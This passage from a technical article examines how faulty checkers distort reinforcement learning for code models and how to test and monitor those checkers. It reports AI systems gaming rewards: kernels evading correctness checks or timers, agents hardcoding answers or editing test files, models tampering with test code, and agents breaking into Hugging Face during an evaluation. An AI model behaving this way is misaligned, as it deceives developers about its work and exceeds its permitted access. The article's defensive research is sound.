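Rad and colleagues turn this into an equation for the course of training. Write p for the probability that the policy's program is incorrect and η for the learning rate. In their simplest model, which treats all correct programs as one option and all incorrect ones as another:

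rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

If J is positive, p falls towards 0. If J is negative, p rises towards 1, and if J is 0, training pushes p in neither direction. The equation also gives no change when p is exactly 1, because a policy that never writes a correct program has no correct programs to reinforce. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change how fast a model learns but not where learning ends, and estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. But real training runs have a fixed budget, so slower learning usually means a worse final model.

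### Do false positives cost more than false negatives?

To test the theory on code, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps. They treated unit test results as correct and flipped them at random. The table shows the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs per setting. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

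| Correct programs rejected | Incorrect programs accepted | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The order matches the prediction, and the last row shows how badly training can go when a checker even slightly favours incorrect programs. The two rows with a J of 0.3 suggest that false positives harm training more than false negatives do.

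Rad and colleagues explain that difference with a result about the end of training, when few errors remain. But their formulas imply that errors eventually shrink faster when there are no false negatives, which would favour the row with only false positives. The J/σ formula explains the difference better. With 13% of programs correct, J/σ is about 1.6 if the checker makes only false negatives and 0.7 if it makes only false positives, because frequent false positives make the rewards more variable. In groups of eight, the advantage gap is about a quarter larger with only false negatives.

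*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about this. It varied the false-negative and false-positive rates of unit-test rewards, using a single random seed. The best average reward was 0.896 with 50% false negatives and 5% false positives, and 0.878 with 5% false negatives and 50% false positives. But when the lower rate was 15% instead of 5%, the reward was lower with more false negatives (0.860) than with more false positives (0.886). The paper doesn't conclude that either kind of error is generally preferable.

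J also does not predict how much noise a particular model can tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the checker reversed its verdicts on 40% of the questions, and 75.9% when the checker made no errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the checker reversed only 30%. J was about 0.2 for Qwen and 0.4 for Llama, so the model with the better checker did worse.

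### When the policy can trigger the error

The derivation of J assumes that all incorrect programs are equally likely to pass. Real checkers are usually deterministic, so a wrong program that passes once will pass every time.

Suppose a checker's only mistake is to accept a trivial program that the policy writes once in a thousand attempts. Its FPR is then about 0.1% and its J about 0.999. If the policy solves the problem only once in ten thousand attempts, about ten of every eleven rewards go to the trivial program. The update makes that program more common, so the FPR rises and J falls towards 0 even though the checker hasn't changed. If the same trick works on many problems, training on each one reinforces it, whereas a correct solution to one problem may help little with the next.

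Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, created such errors deliberately. They trained two models to add and subtract decimals, a task with a perfect checker, and added one kind of mistake to the checker in each run. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B, which started at 20.6%:

| Mistake added to the checker | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
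| Rejects half of the correct answers at random | 84.1% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the true value | 69.2% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% |

Random errors did little damage, even at a rate of 50%. With the loose tolerance, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all responses then got the same reward, so the model had almost nothing left to learn from.

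Some checker errors are worse than others because exploiting them changes how the model solves the problem. The model could open with the trigger word "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic properly, but to use the word "python", it started writing Python code that it couldn't run and made up the output. Training with the "python" trigger therefore reinforced a way of answering that produced wrong results.

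Egashira and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call conditional advantage. They take the responses that contain a trigger, calculate each one's advantage under the perfect checker, and average the results. A positive value means that responses with the trigger are better than average. They then trained OLMo3-7B with many different three-word triggers, including these four:

| Trigger | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
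|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The first two triggers were about equally common, but "reason step by" did more harm. It led the model to repeat its instructions instead of answering, while the other trigger only limited what the model learned. "Let me verify" also had a negative conditional advantage, but it was rarer, and the model learned to answer correctly without that phrase.

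A checker that makes fewer errors can still produce a less accurate model. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the true value, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up less accurate, particularly OLMo. The one-sided tolerance probably pushed the models towards consistently guessing too high or too low.

Making a trick unreliable can keep models from learning it. When "python" earned its undeserved reward only half the time, the models did not learn to exploit it, because correct answers earned more reward. The starting model also matters. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so it never found the loophole.

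Policies also learn to avoid false negatives. In one test, the checker rejected every response in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its responses. Both then improved at arithmetic, though more slowly. A policy can avoid false negatives this way only if it can discover what the checker accepts. For example, if the stored answers always put the smallest task first, a policy can learn to do the same, but it can't learn a tie-break that follows no rule.

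These experiments used simple arithmetic and artificial errors, so they don't show how often real code checkers have such triggers. The pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Which loopholes has training found?

The checks described so far have several kinds of loophole, and the evidence that training finds them is uneven:

| Loophole | Has a policy learned to use it in training? |
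|---|---|
| Meeting a partial property trivially | Yes, in logic puzzles |
| Staying inside a loose tolerance | Yes, in arithmetic with a deliberately loose checker |
| Malformed output that the checker misreads | Yes, when the checker was a language model |
| Sharing a mistake with the reference | Partly, in mathematics with deliberately wrong answers |
| Fitting the program to the test inputs | Seen in finished models, but did not grow in the main training study |

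A model can pass a test that checks only whether the output is sorted by returning an empty list. This takes no skill and works on every sorting problem, so models are likely to learn it. But none of the training studies that Gupta and Joshi tabulate used property tests of ordinary programs as the reward. The clearest case of a learned exploit is still from Helff and colleagues, whose model learned to list the answers to logic puzzles instead of finding a rule.

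The evidence on malformed output comes from language models used as judges. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 94% of a policy's outputs became the bare phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In another, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A contest checker that mishandles NaN has a similar weakness, but a policy is less likely to find it by accident because it has to write a program that outputs NaN.

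Gupta and Joshi report mistakes in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a popular set of Python problems. A random mistake in a reference solution mostly causes false negatives, since few programs will make the same one. A mistake that the policy already tends to make is more dangerous. One experiment replaced correct answers to mathematics questions with a model's own wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The loss was gradual, unlike the sudden collapse that "python" caused, probably because each wrong answer helped on only one question.

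Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built *EvilGenie*, a benchmark for cheating on programming problems, and found that models wrote programs fitted to the test inputs. Some programs solved small inputs by brute force and returned a fixed answer for large ones. In three cases, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote an incomplete solution that passed even the hidden tests, because the test inputs covered the problem poorly. The researchers trained no models, so their results don't show that rewards make such programs more common.

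A policy that can change the checker can pass without using any of these loopholes. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which two of eight models learned through reinforcement learning alone to interfere with the test code. In another study, a small model ended up doing so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. Better properties or tolerances can't prevent this, so the checker has to run where the policy's program can't reach it.

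### Fast kernels that skip the work

Rewards for GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors, combine several of these weaknesses. The aim is usually to make the kernel faster. The checker runs the kernel and a trusted reference on sampled inputs, compares the results within a tolerance, and measures the time. Skipping part of the calculation is an easy way to save time, so a kernel that does this without failing the comparison earns a higher speed reward.

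KernelBench, a 2025 benchmark with 250 tasks, originally compared each kernel with the reference on five random inputs. It allowed a difference of up to 0.01 plus 1% of the reference value. If the correct results are all between −0.01 and 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros passes. For example, if the correct results are 0.004, −0.002 and 0.007, the zero kernel is wrong by 100% on each one, but every difference is below 0.01.

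Some tasks had a different problem, which was that the expected output was 0 for every input. In one, the reference adjusts numbers so that each group averages 0 and then takes the overall average. With the benchmark's starting settings, the result is always 0, apart from rounding. Training the network usually changes those settings, and a kernel that always returns 0 would then be wrong. In another task, the reference subtracts a number from itself, so returning 0 is correct for every input. A stricter tolerance or more random inputs would not fix either task, because the first needs different settings and the second needs a different calculation.

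The best-known failure came from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. In February 2025, it announced the AI CUDA Engineer and said the system had made many kernels 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers soon found that one kernel with a claimed 150-fold speedup was about three times slower than the original. Sakana AI then acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

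The AI CUDA Engineer used language models to search for better programs and did not train a model on the reward. But repeated search and training both favour whatever scores well, and training has produced similar results. In 2025 the coding-agent company Cognition reported that its Kevin-32B model, while being trained on KernelBench tasks, sometimes copied the reference or fell back on it when its own kernel failed. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that 82 of 250 kernels from its trained model had moved work to where the timer didn't measure it. These kernels could compute the right answer and still get a false reward for speed.

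*Dr. Kernel* (2026) also describes this kind of training as vulnerable to reward hacking and to "lazy optimization", in which the model produces kernels that are trivially correct but bring little real speedup.

### A leaky test suite that the policy didn't exploit

Weak tests can accept incorrect programs for years without models learning to exploit the weakness in training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied this with MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and an extended version that adds about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with the original tests as the reward and another with only the additional tests. Both copies used the same 250 problems, and Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

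After 400 steps, the copies trained on the original tests had a training reward 8.37 percentage points higher than the other copies. On 292 other problems, their solve rate was 0.20 points lower, with a plausible range from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 points higher. The weak tests inflated the training reward but did little measurable harm to the model's performance on other problems.

The share of rewards that went to false positives hardly changed either, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Zhang then trained two other small models for 800 steps, with three seeds each, and again found no growth. The result is firm for the DeepSeek model but less certain for the Llama model, where the experiment had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points.

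Part of the explanation is that many of the programs counted as "false positives" were not wrong. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 from the Qwen runs and confirmed that about 48% were incorrect. Most of the others failed the additional tests because of a faulty test, an invalid input, a different convention or a time limit.

The remaining errors also had no common trigger. On the problem with the most persistent false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. They looked like real attempts to solve it, and the untrained models had already made the same kinds of mistake. When correct and incorrect programs in a group both pass, they get the same advantage, so the update doesn't favour the incorrect ones. In about 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, but training on each of these groups apparently reinforced a mistake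 specific to its problem.

By contrast, the same trick, listing answers, worked on every logic puzzle. Model size may matter too, since Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and Helff and colleagues' had seven billion. A stronger model might recognise that a problem has only three simple tests and write a program just for those. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

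### Strict checks can provoke cheating

False negatives also give models an incentive to cheat, because when a checker rejects correct solutions, cheating can be the only way to earn a reward. A strict checker is therefore not necessarily safer than a lax one.

Gabor and colleagues gave coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, along with most of the tests and permission to edit any file. Nine of the problems had a checker that accepted only one of several valid answers, or test inputs that broke the problem's rules. The agents wrote expected answers directly into their programs far more often on those nine:

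| Agent | Defective problems (9) | Sound problems (145) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 44.4% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 2.1% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.2% | 0% |

The percentages for the defective problems represent only four, three and two problems, but the difference is hard to dismiss. In one of these problems, the stored answer followed no rule, so even a skilled programmer could hardly pass without copying it.

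Gomez, whose list of LiveCodeBench defects came up earlier, repeated the test with newer models. Eight models cheated in 85 of 360 attempts (23.6%) on nine defective problems, and almost never on nine sound ones. In 50 of the 85 they copied answers into the program, and in the other 35 they changed the test files. Gomez kept only models that had cheated at least 8% of the time in a first trial and dropped six others, so the 23.6% is not typical of all models. The rate ranged from 2.5% to 77.5% depending on the problem.

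Gomez then gave the models a written rule against cheating and a tool for reporting a broken test. The cheating rate fell to 5.3%, and the models solved about as many problems as before. Much of the cheating therefore happened because the models had no acceptable alternative. Gomez points to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Some of the evaluation's tasks were impossible as configured. The 198 tasks that no model had previously solved made up 22% of the evaluation but accounted for 93% of what the agents discussed on an improvised message channel.

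Neither benchmark involved training, but an example shows how a defective checker would affect an update. Suppose the checker rejects seven honest, correct programs and accepts an eighth that contains a copied answer. GRPO then strongly reinforces the accepted program and makes the other seven less likely, as in the scheduling example. A checker that accepted all valid answers would have rewarded the seven honest programs too, so the copied answer would have had no advantage over them. Training studies offer some support for this. Gupta and Joshi report that models return to tampering with their tests most readily when legitimate rewards are scarce.

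A model can copy the expected answers only if it has access to them. A policy trained on contest problems usually sees only the examples in the problem statement, so a strict checker with hidden tests is more likely to leave it with no reward. An agent that works inside a software project can often read and edit the tests, so it can learn to cheat when they reject correct code.

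## How can a checker be tested before and during training?

A checker is a program too, so its author can give it tests of its own. Each test is an output whose correct verdict the author already knows. For the special judge of the scheduling problem, with edges from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4, useful wrong outputs break one condition each:

| Output | Correct verdict | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 1 4 2 | Accept | A valid order that differs from the stored 1 2 3 4 |
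| 2 1 3 4 | Reject | The edge rule |
| 1 2 4 4 | Reject | The rule against repeats |
| 1 2 5 4 | Reject | The range of task numbers |
| 1 2 3 4 4 | Reject | The rule that the output must end there |

If the judge doesn't check one of the four rules, it may accept the output that breaks only that rule. An output that breaks several rules is a weaker test, because a judge that lacks one rule can still reject it under another.

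Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company screened its training tasks. For tasks that an agent performs by typing commands, a script with the reference solution had to earn full reward in all five runs, and a script that did nothing had to earn no reward in any of five runs. Repeating the runs catches some inconsistent checkers, but a checker that fails a correct solution one time in ten would still pass all five reference-solution runs 59% of the time.

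The two scripts also don't test anything between a perfect solution and no solution. Reflection therefore gave another agent a list of known tricks and had it try to earn full reward with a wrong or incomplete solution. The company dropped every task where the agent succeeded. For contest problems, the company checked that the comparison script matched the problem statement on capital letters, spacing and numerical precision.

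### Attacking the checker before using it

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, describe a system that searches for inputs that break contest programs. Before the search starts, the system attacks its own checker:

1. A language model writes a checker from the problem statement.
2. The model studies the checker and proposes a small test input with two outputs. One is wrong but looks valid, and the other is correct but unlike the reference answer.
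3. The system runs the checker on both outputs. A checker that accepts the wrong one is too loose, and a checker that rejects the correct one is too strict.
4. A separate model reviews the input, the reasoning and the supposedly correct output against the problem's rules.
5. If the case survives the review, the first model rewrites the checker with the case added to its instructions. The loop stops after a set number of attacks in a row have failed.

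The review matters because a language model also produced the "correct" output. If that output were wrong, the rewritten checker would accept a wrong answer. Small inputs help because both models can work out the answer step by step.

Such an attack can expose parsing errors like those in one checker from CodeContests+. The problem is to split a phone number into groups of two or three digits, joined by hyphens, so 1234 must become 12-34. The checker deletes all spaces before it checks the groups, and its splitting function ignores a hyphen at the end, so it also accepts the invalid outputs "1 2-34" and "12-34-". The repaired version checks every character.

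The system tests each validator the same way, with forbidden inputs that look legal and legal inputs that look odd. One validator from CodeContests+ rejected memory blocks of size 1, which the problem allows, so no test could include them. Another allowed almost two million friendships in a social network, although the problem statement sets a limit of 100,000. A correct program written for the smaller limit could then run out of time and fail.

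Human experts had to write or repair the tools in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on difficult problems where the check is itself a hard problem. That figure excludes the manual review that Shi and colleagues did for the benchmark they built with the system, which covered every validator and checker that the calibration had changed.

### Faulty checkers or missing inputs?

After calibration, the system reads programs that the existing tests wrongly accepted and writes inputs to break them. A new input counts only if the validator accepts it, a trusted solution passes on it and the target program fails. Shi and colleagues measured the effect of each step on 1,000 problems that need a special judge. The last two columns convert their rates into programs per thousand:

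| Tests | TNR | TPR | Incorrect but accepted | Correct but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | 82.18% | 95.34% | 178 | 47 |
| With better validators | 82.08% | 95.50% | 179 | 45 |
| With better checkers too | 84.04% | 96.62% | 160 | 34 |
| With adversarial inputs too | 96.05% | 96.38% | 40 | 36 |

Better checkers removed about 20 wrong acceptances per thousand, and the new inputs removed about 120. Most of the wrongly accepted programs had therefore printed correct outputs on the old tests, where a better checker could not have caught them. Better checkers helped correct programs more, cutting wrong rejections by a quarter. Better validators slightly lowered the share of incorrect programs rejected (the TNR), because some of those programs had been failing only on invalid inputs.

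The balance could differ in another collection. CodeContests+ already had a checker for every problem, so a collection that relies on exact match would probably gain more from new checkers. The 96% probably also overstates how well the new inputs work, since the system designed them to break particular programs and the TNR appears to count those same programs.

Shi and colleagues also trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on each version of the tests, using a variant of GRPO. Their percentages correspond to 122 of 287 LiveCodeBench problems solved at the first attempt before training, 126 after training with the old tests, and 134 after training with the new ones. The model trained with the new tests solved more, but a difference of eight problems between two trained models could easily be chance.

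### Planting faults on purpose

Mutation testing measures how many wrong programs a set of properties can catch. The tester makes many copies of a correct program, puts one small fault in each, and runs the properties on every copy. The faulty copies are called mutants, and the share that the properties catch is the mutation score. Ravi and Coblenz used mutants to compare kinds of property in existing tests.

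Here are five mutants of a sorting program, each run on the input [3, 2, 3, 1]. From left to right, each set of conditions is stricter than the one before:

| Planted fault | Output | In order | In order, same set | In order, same set and length | In order, permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty list | [ ] | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Drops repeats | [1, 2, 3] | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
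| Drops repeats, then pads with the smallest number | [1, 1, 2, 3] | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Leaves the last number where it was | [2, 3, 3, 1] | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Sorts from high to low | [3, 3, 2, 1] | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Mutation score | | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |

A sixth mutant might compare numbers with "at least" instead of "greater than". On plain numbers its output never changes, so no property can catch it and the tester should leave it out of the count. Someone has to recognise such harmless mutants, which takes time. (If the task required a stable sort, this mutant could be a real fault.)

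The score depends on the inputs as well as the properties. If the generator never produced a repeated number, the two mutants that drop repeats would survive even the permutation test, whose score would fall to 60%. A surviving mutant therefore points to either a missing condition or a missing input. The score also depends on which faults the tester plants. With only the last two mutants in the table, the weakest property would score 100%.

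A high mutation score doesn't rule out false negatives. Exact match rejects every mutant whose output differs from the stored one, but it also rejects correct programs whose output differs. The tester should therefore run several correct programs that use different methods and break ties differently, and count how many the check rejects. It also helps to add the policy's own failed programs to the mutants, because small planted edits may not resemble the mistakes a model makes.

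All this work happens before training, so it takes fairly little compute. Testing a hundred mutants on 300 inputs each takes 30,000 runs per problem, and these need repeating only if the check changes.

### Drawing new inputs during training

A fixed set of 100 random inputs has a 37% chance of missing a fault that affects 1% of inputs, and if it does, it misses that fault throughout training. If the system instead draws 100 new inputs each time the problem comes up, a program with the fault has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing ten times in a row. All the programs in a group should still be tested on the same inputs, or some of the differences in reward will be due to luck.

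Comparing outputs with a trusted program takes more computation this way, because that program has to run on every new input and its old answers can't be reused. The judge for the scheduling problem avoids this extra computation because it needs only the input and the output, though the generator and validator still have to run each time.

New seeds can't help if the generator never produces an input that exposes the error, or if the property is so weak that an empty list always passes. There is also little direct evidence that they help in training. Gupta and Joshi found defences against exploitable errors that had been tested in reinforcement learning, but none of those tests compared new inputs with fixed ones. The closest result comes from the arithmetic experiments, in which models did not learn a trick that earned undeserved reward only half the time.

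### Do a checker's errors change as the policy learns?

Developers usually measure a checker's error rates once, on a fixed set of programs. The policy keeps changing during training, so the checker may wrongly accept a larger share of its later programs. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that judged answers without a reference and rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. This happened outside reinforcement learning, and they only hypothesize a similar drift in checkers that have reference answers.

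Gupta and Joshi report a run trained on majority votes in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within some 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising. In Zhang's runs with leaky Python tests, the share of undeserved rewards hardly changed. Developers therefore can't assume that rewards will become less accurate or stay as accurate as they were, so they have to measure this during training.

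Developers can measure a checker's error rates by saving a sample of the policy's programs from the start and end of training and having a trusted judge label them as correct or incorrect. The judge can be either a person or a much larger set of tests. The developers then calculate the share of incorrect programs the checker accepted and, separately, the share of correct programs it rejected. If it accepted 10 of 200 incorrect programs, the false positive rate is 5%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 9%.

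An early sample alone can miss the most important errors. If the policy writes a trick program once in a thousand attempts, a sample of 200 will contain none 82% of the time. Late in training the trick may fill half the sample, but by then the developers have used most of the run's compute. It makes sense to take smaller samples during training as well.

Labelling takes the most work, and it can't rely on another set of tests alone. When Zhang reviewed the programs that extended tests had rejected, only about half proved to be wrong. But developers can focus the labelling where it is most useful. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhang found that auditing 16 programs per problem was enough to predict where the tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the undeserved rewards.

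### Reviewing what the checker accepts

For problems with a special judge, accepted outputs that differ from the reference answer deserve the closest review, because the judge can wrongly accept only these. ScaleBox already separates them. A reviewer could check a few dozen every hundred training steps, starting with patterns that have recently become more common. Reviewing 50 outputs at five minutes each takes about four hours.

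A model can do some of the reviewing. Before admitting a task to training, Reflection used one to look for reward hacking in successful attempts. But such reviews miss a lot. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of a language-model detector on artificial hacks by coding agents. The detector scored 0.45 out of 1, which rose to 0.63 when it could compare ten attempts at once. It scored at most 0.4 on hacks that depended on the meaning of the code.

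### Adding a second check

A second check that runs only on rejected outputs, as ScaleBox's judges do, can recover correct programs but can't remove false positives. Gupta and Joshi describe a small math verifier of this kind that added 2.6 to 2.8 points after training and made each step about 6% slower. A larger combination of rules and a model added 2.3 points and took 25.7% more training time.

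A second check can remove false positives only if it runs on outputs that the first check accepted. Zheng and colleagues found that judges written by GPT-5.2 accepted 96.3% of correct programs and rejected 86.5% of incorrect ones. If two such judges made independent mistakes and a program had to satisfy both, the pair would reject 98.2% of incorrect programs but accept only 92.7% of correct ones.

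Real judges share mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. A second check should therefore work differently from the first. Helff and colleagues' check with renamed puzzles is one example, and it kept the model from listing answers during training.

For reports, spreadsheets and similar work, Reflection had one judge score the work against a list of criteria and a separate judge decide whether it achieved its purpose. Disagreement between them exposed weak criteria before training. During training, another judge looked for shortcuts in the agent's work and set the reward to 0 when it found one. Reflection used these measures together, so the model's results can't show how much each contributed.

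The second check could also be a trusted one that needs more resources and runs only occasionally. In the arithmetic experiments with deliberate checker errors, using a perfect checker on every tenth step was enough to turn a permanent plateau into a delay. Preventing a collapse required a perfect checker on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. Perfect checkers for ordinary programs are rare, so using one on half of all steps would be difficult.

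Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors inside reinforcement learning. Each covered one task or a few models. No defence in their survey has been shown to handle both random and exploitable errors.

### What a training study should report

Studies rarely describe their checkers well enough for others to reproduce the errors. Gupta and Joshi propose a list of things to report, which includes the following:

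| Topic | What to report |
|---|---|
| Checker | Version and settings, and separately the program that grades the final evaluation |
| Errors | False positive and false negative rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training, with margins of error |
| Attacks | Results of deliberate attempts to fool any checker that is a language model |
| Training | A trusted score beside the training reward, repeated runs, and success over several attempts as well as one |
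| Evaluation | More than one family of models, comparison runs with random rewards, and problems newer than the model |
| Data | An audit of the reference answers, and the checker's verdicts |

One Qwen model gained 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark when trained with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. Without a random-reward comparison, researchers could credit their checker with an improvement that almost any reward would have produced. The benchmark's problems may also have been in the model's training data, which is why the list includes newer ones.

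Zheng and colleagues measured their judges' errors on submissions to other problems, not on the policy's own programs. Checking a sample of the policy's accepted programs would have shown how many of the extra rewards went to correct programs.

### Training models to write the tests

Missing test inputs cause many wrong acceptances, so some researchers train models to find them. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train one model both to solve problems and to write tests, each consisting of an input and a predicted output. In the first stage, the model earns a reward of 1 if a trusted solution produces the predicted output. In the second stage, the test must also make a particular incorrect program fail. These programs come from the model's own recent attempts, so they change as the model improves.

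The order of the stages matters. A small model that started with the second stage received almost no reward for many steps, because it could rarely write a test that met both conditions. Xu and colleagues moved from the first stage to the second once about 75% of the model's tests were right.

A seven-billion-parameter model then wrote 32 programs per LiveCodeBench problem and selected one using its own tests. The selected program was correct 48.8% of the time after training, compared with 43.0% before. Better tests explain only part of this gain, since the model's accuracy when it wrote a single program also rose, from 28.6% to 37.0%. Before training, the model selected correct programs more often with the public tests alone (46.0%) than with its own.

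The rewards are based on the assumption that each problem has one right answer, so a test that accepts only the trusted solution's order in the scheduling problem would count as sound. The reward formula also doesn't check that the input is valid. Xu and colleagues didn't use the generated tests to reward the model's programs during training, which limited the harm such tests could do.

Arbiter, the model that Deng and colleagues trained, avoids both problems by writing only a program that generates an input. A validator checks the input, and the problem's own checker compares the candidate's output with a reference solution's. Arbiter can run code while it investigates a candidate, but it can't see the official tests or the reference solution. When a candidate is incorrect, the reward for rejecting it has several parts:

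| Achievement | Reward |
|---|---|
| Says that the program is incorrect | 0.05 |
| Submits an input generator that runs | 0.05 |
| Produces a valid input | 0.10 |
| Breaks the program with that input | 0.75 |
| Names the right type of failure | 0.05 |

The reward for the verdict is small because a model being trained as a checker can exploit it. In a trial run that rewarded only correct verdicts, 85% of the candidates were incorrect, so the model could score well by rejecting nearly everything. Its training reward rose, but its accuracy on other programs stayed between 56% and 58%, and it almost stopped running code.

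After training with the full reward, Arbiter broke 62.7% of the incorrect programs in two benchmarks, up from 40.6%. It also received a bonus for breaking a program that the official tests had accepted. GPT-5.5 broke 81.5% without running any code, but its output tokens cost about $0.29 per program, compared with $0.0045 for Arbiter. For a training run with five million programs, that would be roughly $1.5 million compared with $22,500, excluding the cost of running code.

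Deng and colleagues used Arbiter to select and repair programs, not to reward a policy. If its verdicts were the reward, many correct programs would go unrewarded, since Arbiter recognised only 67% of those written for the harder USACO problems. The inputs it finds are safer to use, because the validator, reference solution and checker confirm each one. Developers could add the confirmed inputs to the permanent test set and leave Arbiter's verdicts out of the reward.

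## Can a trained model find solutions its checker's author did not foresee?

A model trained on a checker's verdicts can find solutions that the checker's author did not foresee, even though the author wrote the conditions the checker enforces. The method can be new, since ordinary tests already accept any algorithm that prints the right output in time. The output can also be new. The best-known example is a search for faster ways to multiply matrices, in which the checker accepted an answer that nobody had known how to produce.

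### Checking a faster way to multiply

Multiplying complex numbers is a small version of the problem. The product of a + bi and c + di is (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i, which takes four multiplications of ordinary numbers to compute. Three are enough if we compute ac, bd and (a + b)(c + d), because subtracting the first two from the third gives ad + bc. To check this shortcut, we only have to expand the brackets and compare the terms.

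Matrices allow similar shortcuts. The textbook method for two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. Write aᵢ and bⱼ for the entries of the two matrices and cₖ for the entries of their product. Each multiplication in such a method has the form:

mᵣ = (Σᵢ uᵣᵢ aᵢ) × (Σⱼ vᵣⱼ bⱼ)

Each entry of the product is then a sum of these results, cₖ = Σᵣ wᵣₖ mᵣ. The method is correct if, for every i, j and k:

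Σᵣ uᵣᵢ vᵣⱼ wᵣₖ = 1 if the term aᵢbⱼ belongs in cₖ, and 0 otherwise

Multiplying 4 × 4 matrices gives 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 of these conditions, which a computer can test almost instantly. The coefficients u, v and w are the witness. The person writing the check needs to know what matrix multiplication is, but not how to do it in fewer steps.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that used such a check. The user supplies a starting program and a function that scores results. Language models propose changes to the program, the system runs and scores each new version, and the better versions go into later prompts to be changed further. Here, the evolving program searched for coefficients. Its score depended on the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number from different random starts. The evaluator rounded each coefficient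 to the nearest whole number or half, so a method that was only approximately right couldn't pass.

These are some of the results:

| Matrices | Textbook method | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 by 3 × 3 | 27 | 23 | 23 |
| 2 × 4 by 4 × 5 | 40 | 33 | 32 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4 | 64 | 49 | 48 |
| 3 × 4 by 4 × 7 | 84 | 66 | 63 |
| 4 × 5 by 5 × 6 | 120 | 93 | 90 |

According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved on the best known method for 14 of 54 sizes and matched it for 38, which leaves two where it fell short. The 4 × 4 result drew the most attention because nobody had beaten 49 in this setting for 56 years. (Methods with fewer multiplications already existed, but they either worked only in special arithmetic or couldn't be applied repeatedly to build up larger matrices.)

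An exact-match check with Strassen's coefficients as the reference answer would have rejected the new method. A special judge that treated 49 as the best possible value would have returned Fail, the verdict for an answer better than the jury's.

### Does this carry over to training?

AlphaEvolve uses a score to guide a search, not to train a model's weights by reinforcement learning. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), which uses the same approach on another problem, points out that the discovery happens entirely while existing models are running, so the models are no better at mathematics afterwards.

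An earlier DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, did use reinforcement learning on the same multiplication problem. It found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, though only in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1. So training on a score can also produce outputs that no person had found. But AlphaTensor was a specialised network, not a language model that writes programs. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) adds that DeepMind conceded it couldn't extend the system to other problems.

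The check would accept a new kind of answer from a language model trained on contest problems, but the model still has to write one. AlphaEvolve can try thousands of programs on a single problem and build on the best. Its score also rewards partial progress, whereas a model trained with a pass-or-fail reward learns nothing until one of its programs passes.

### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

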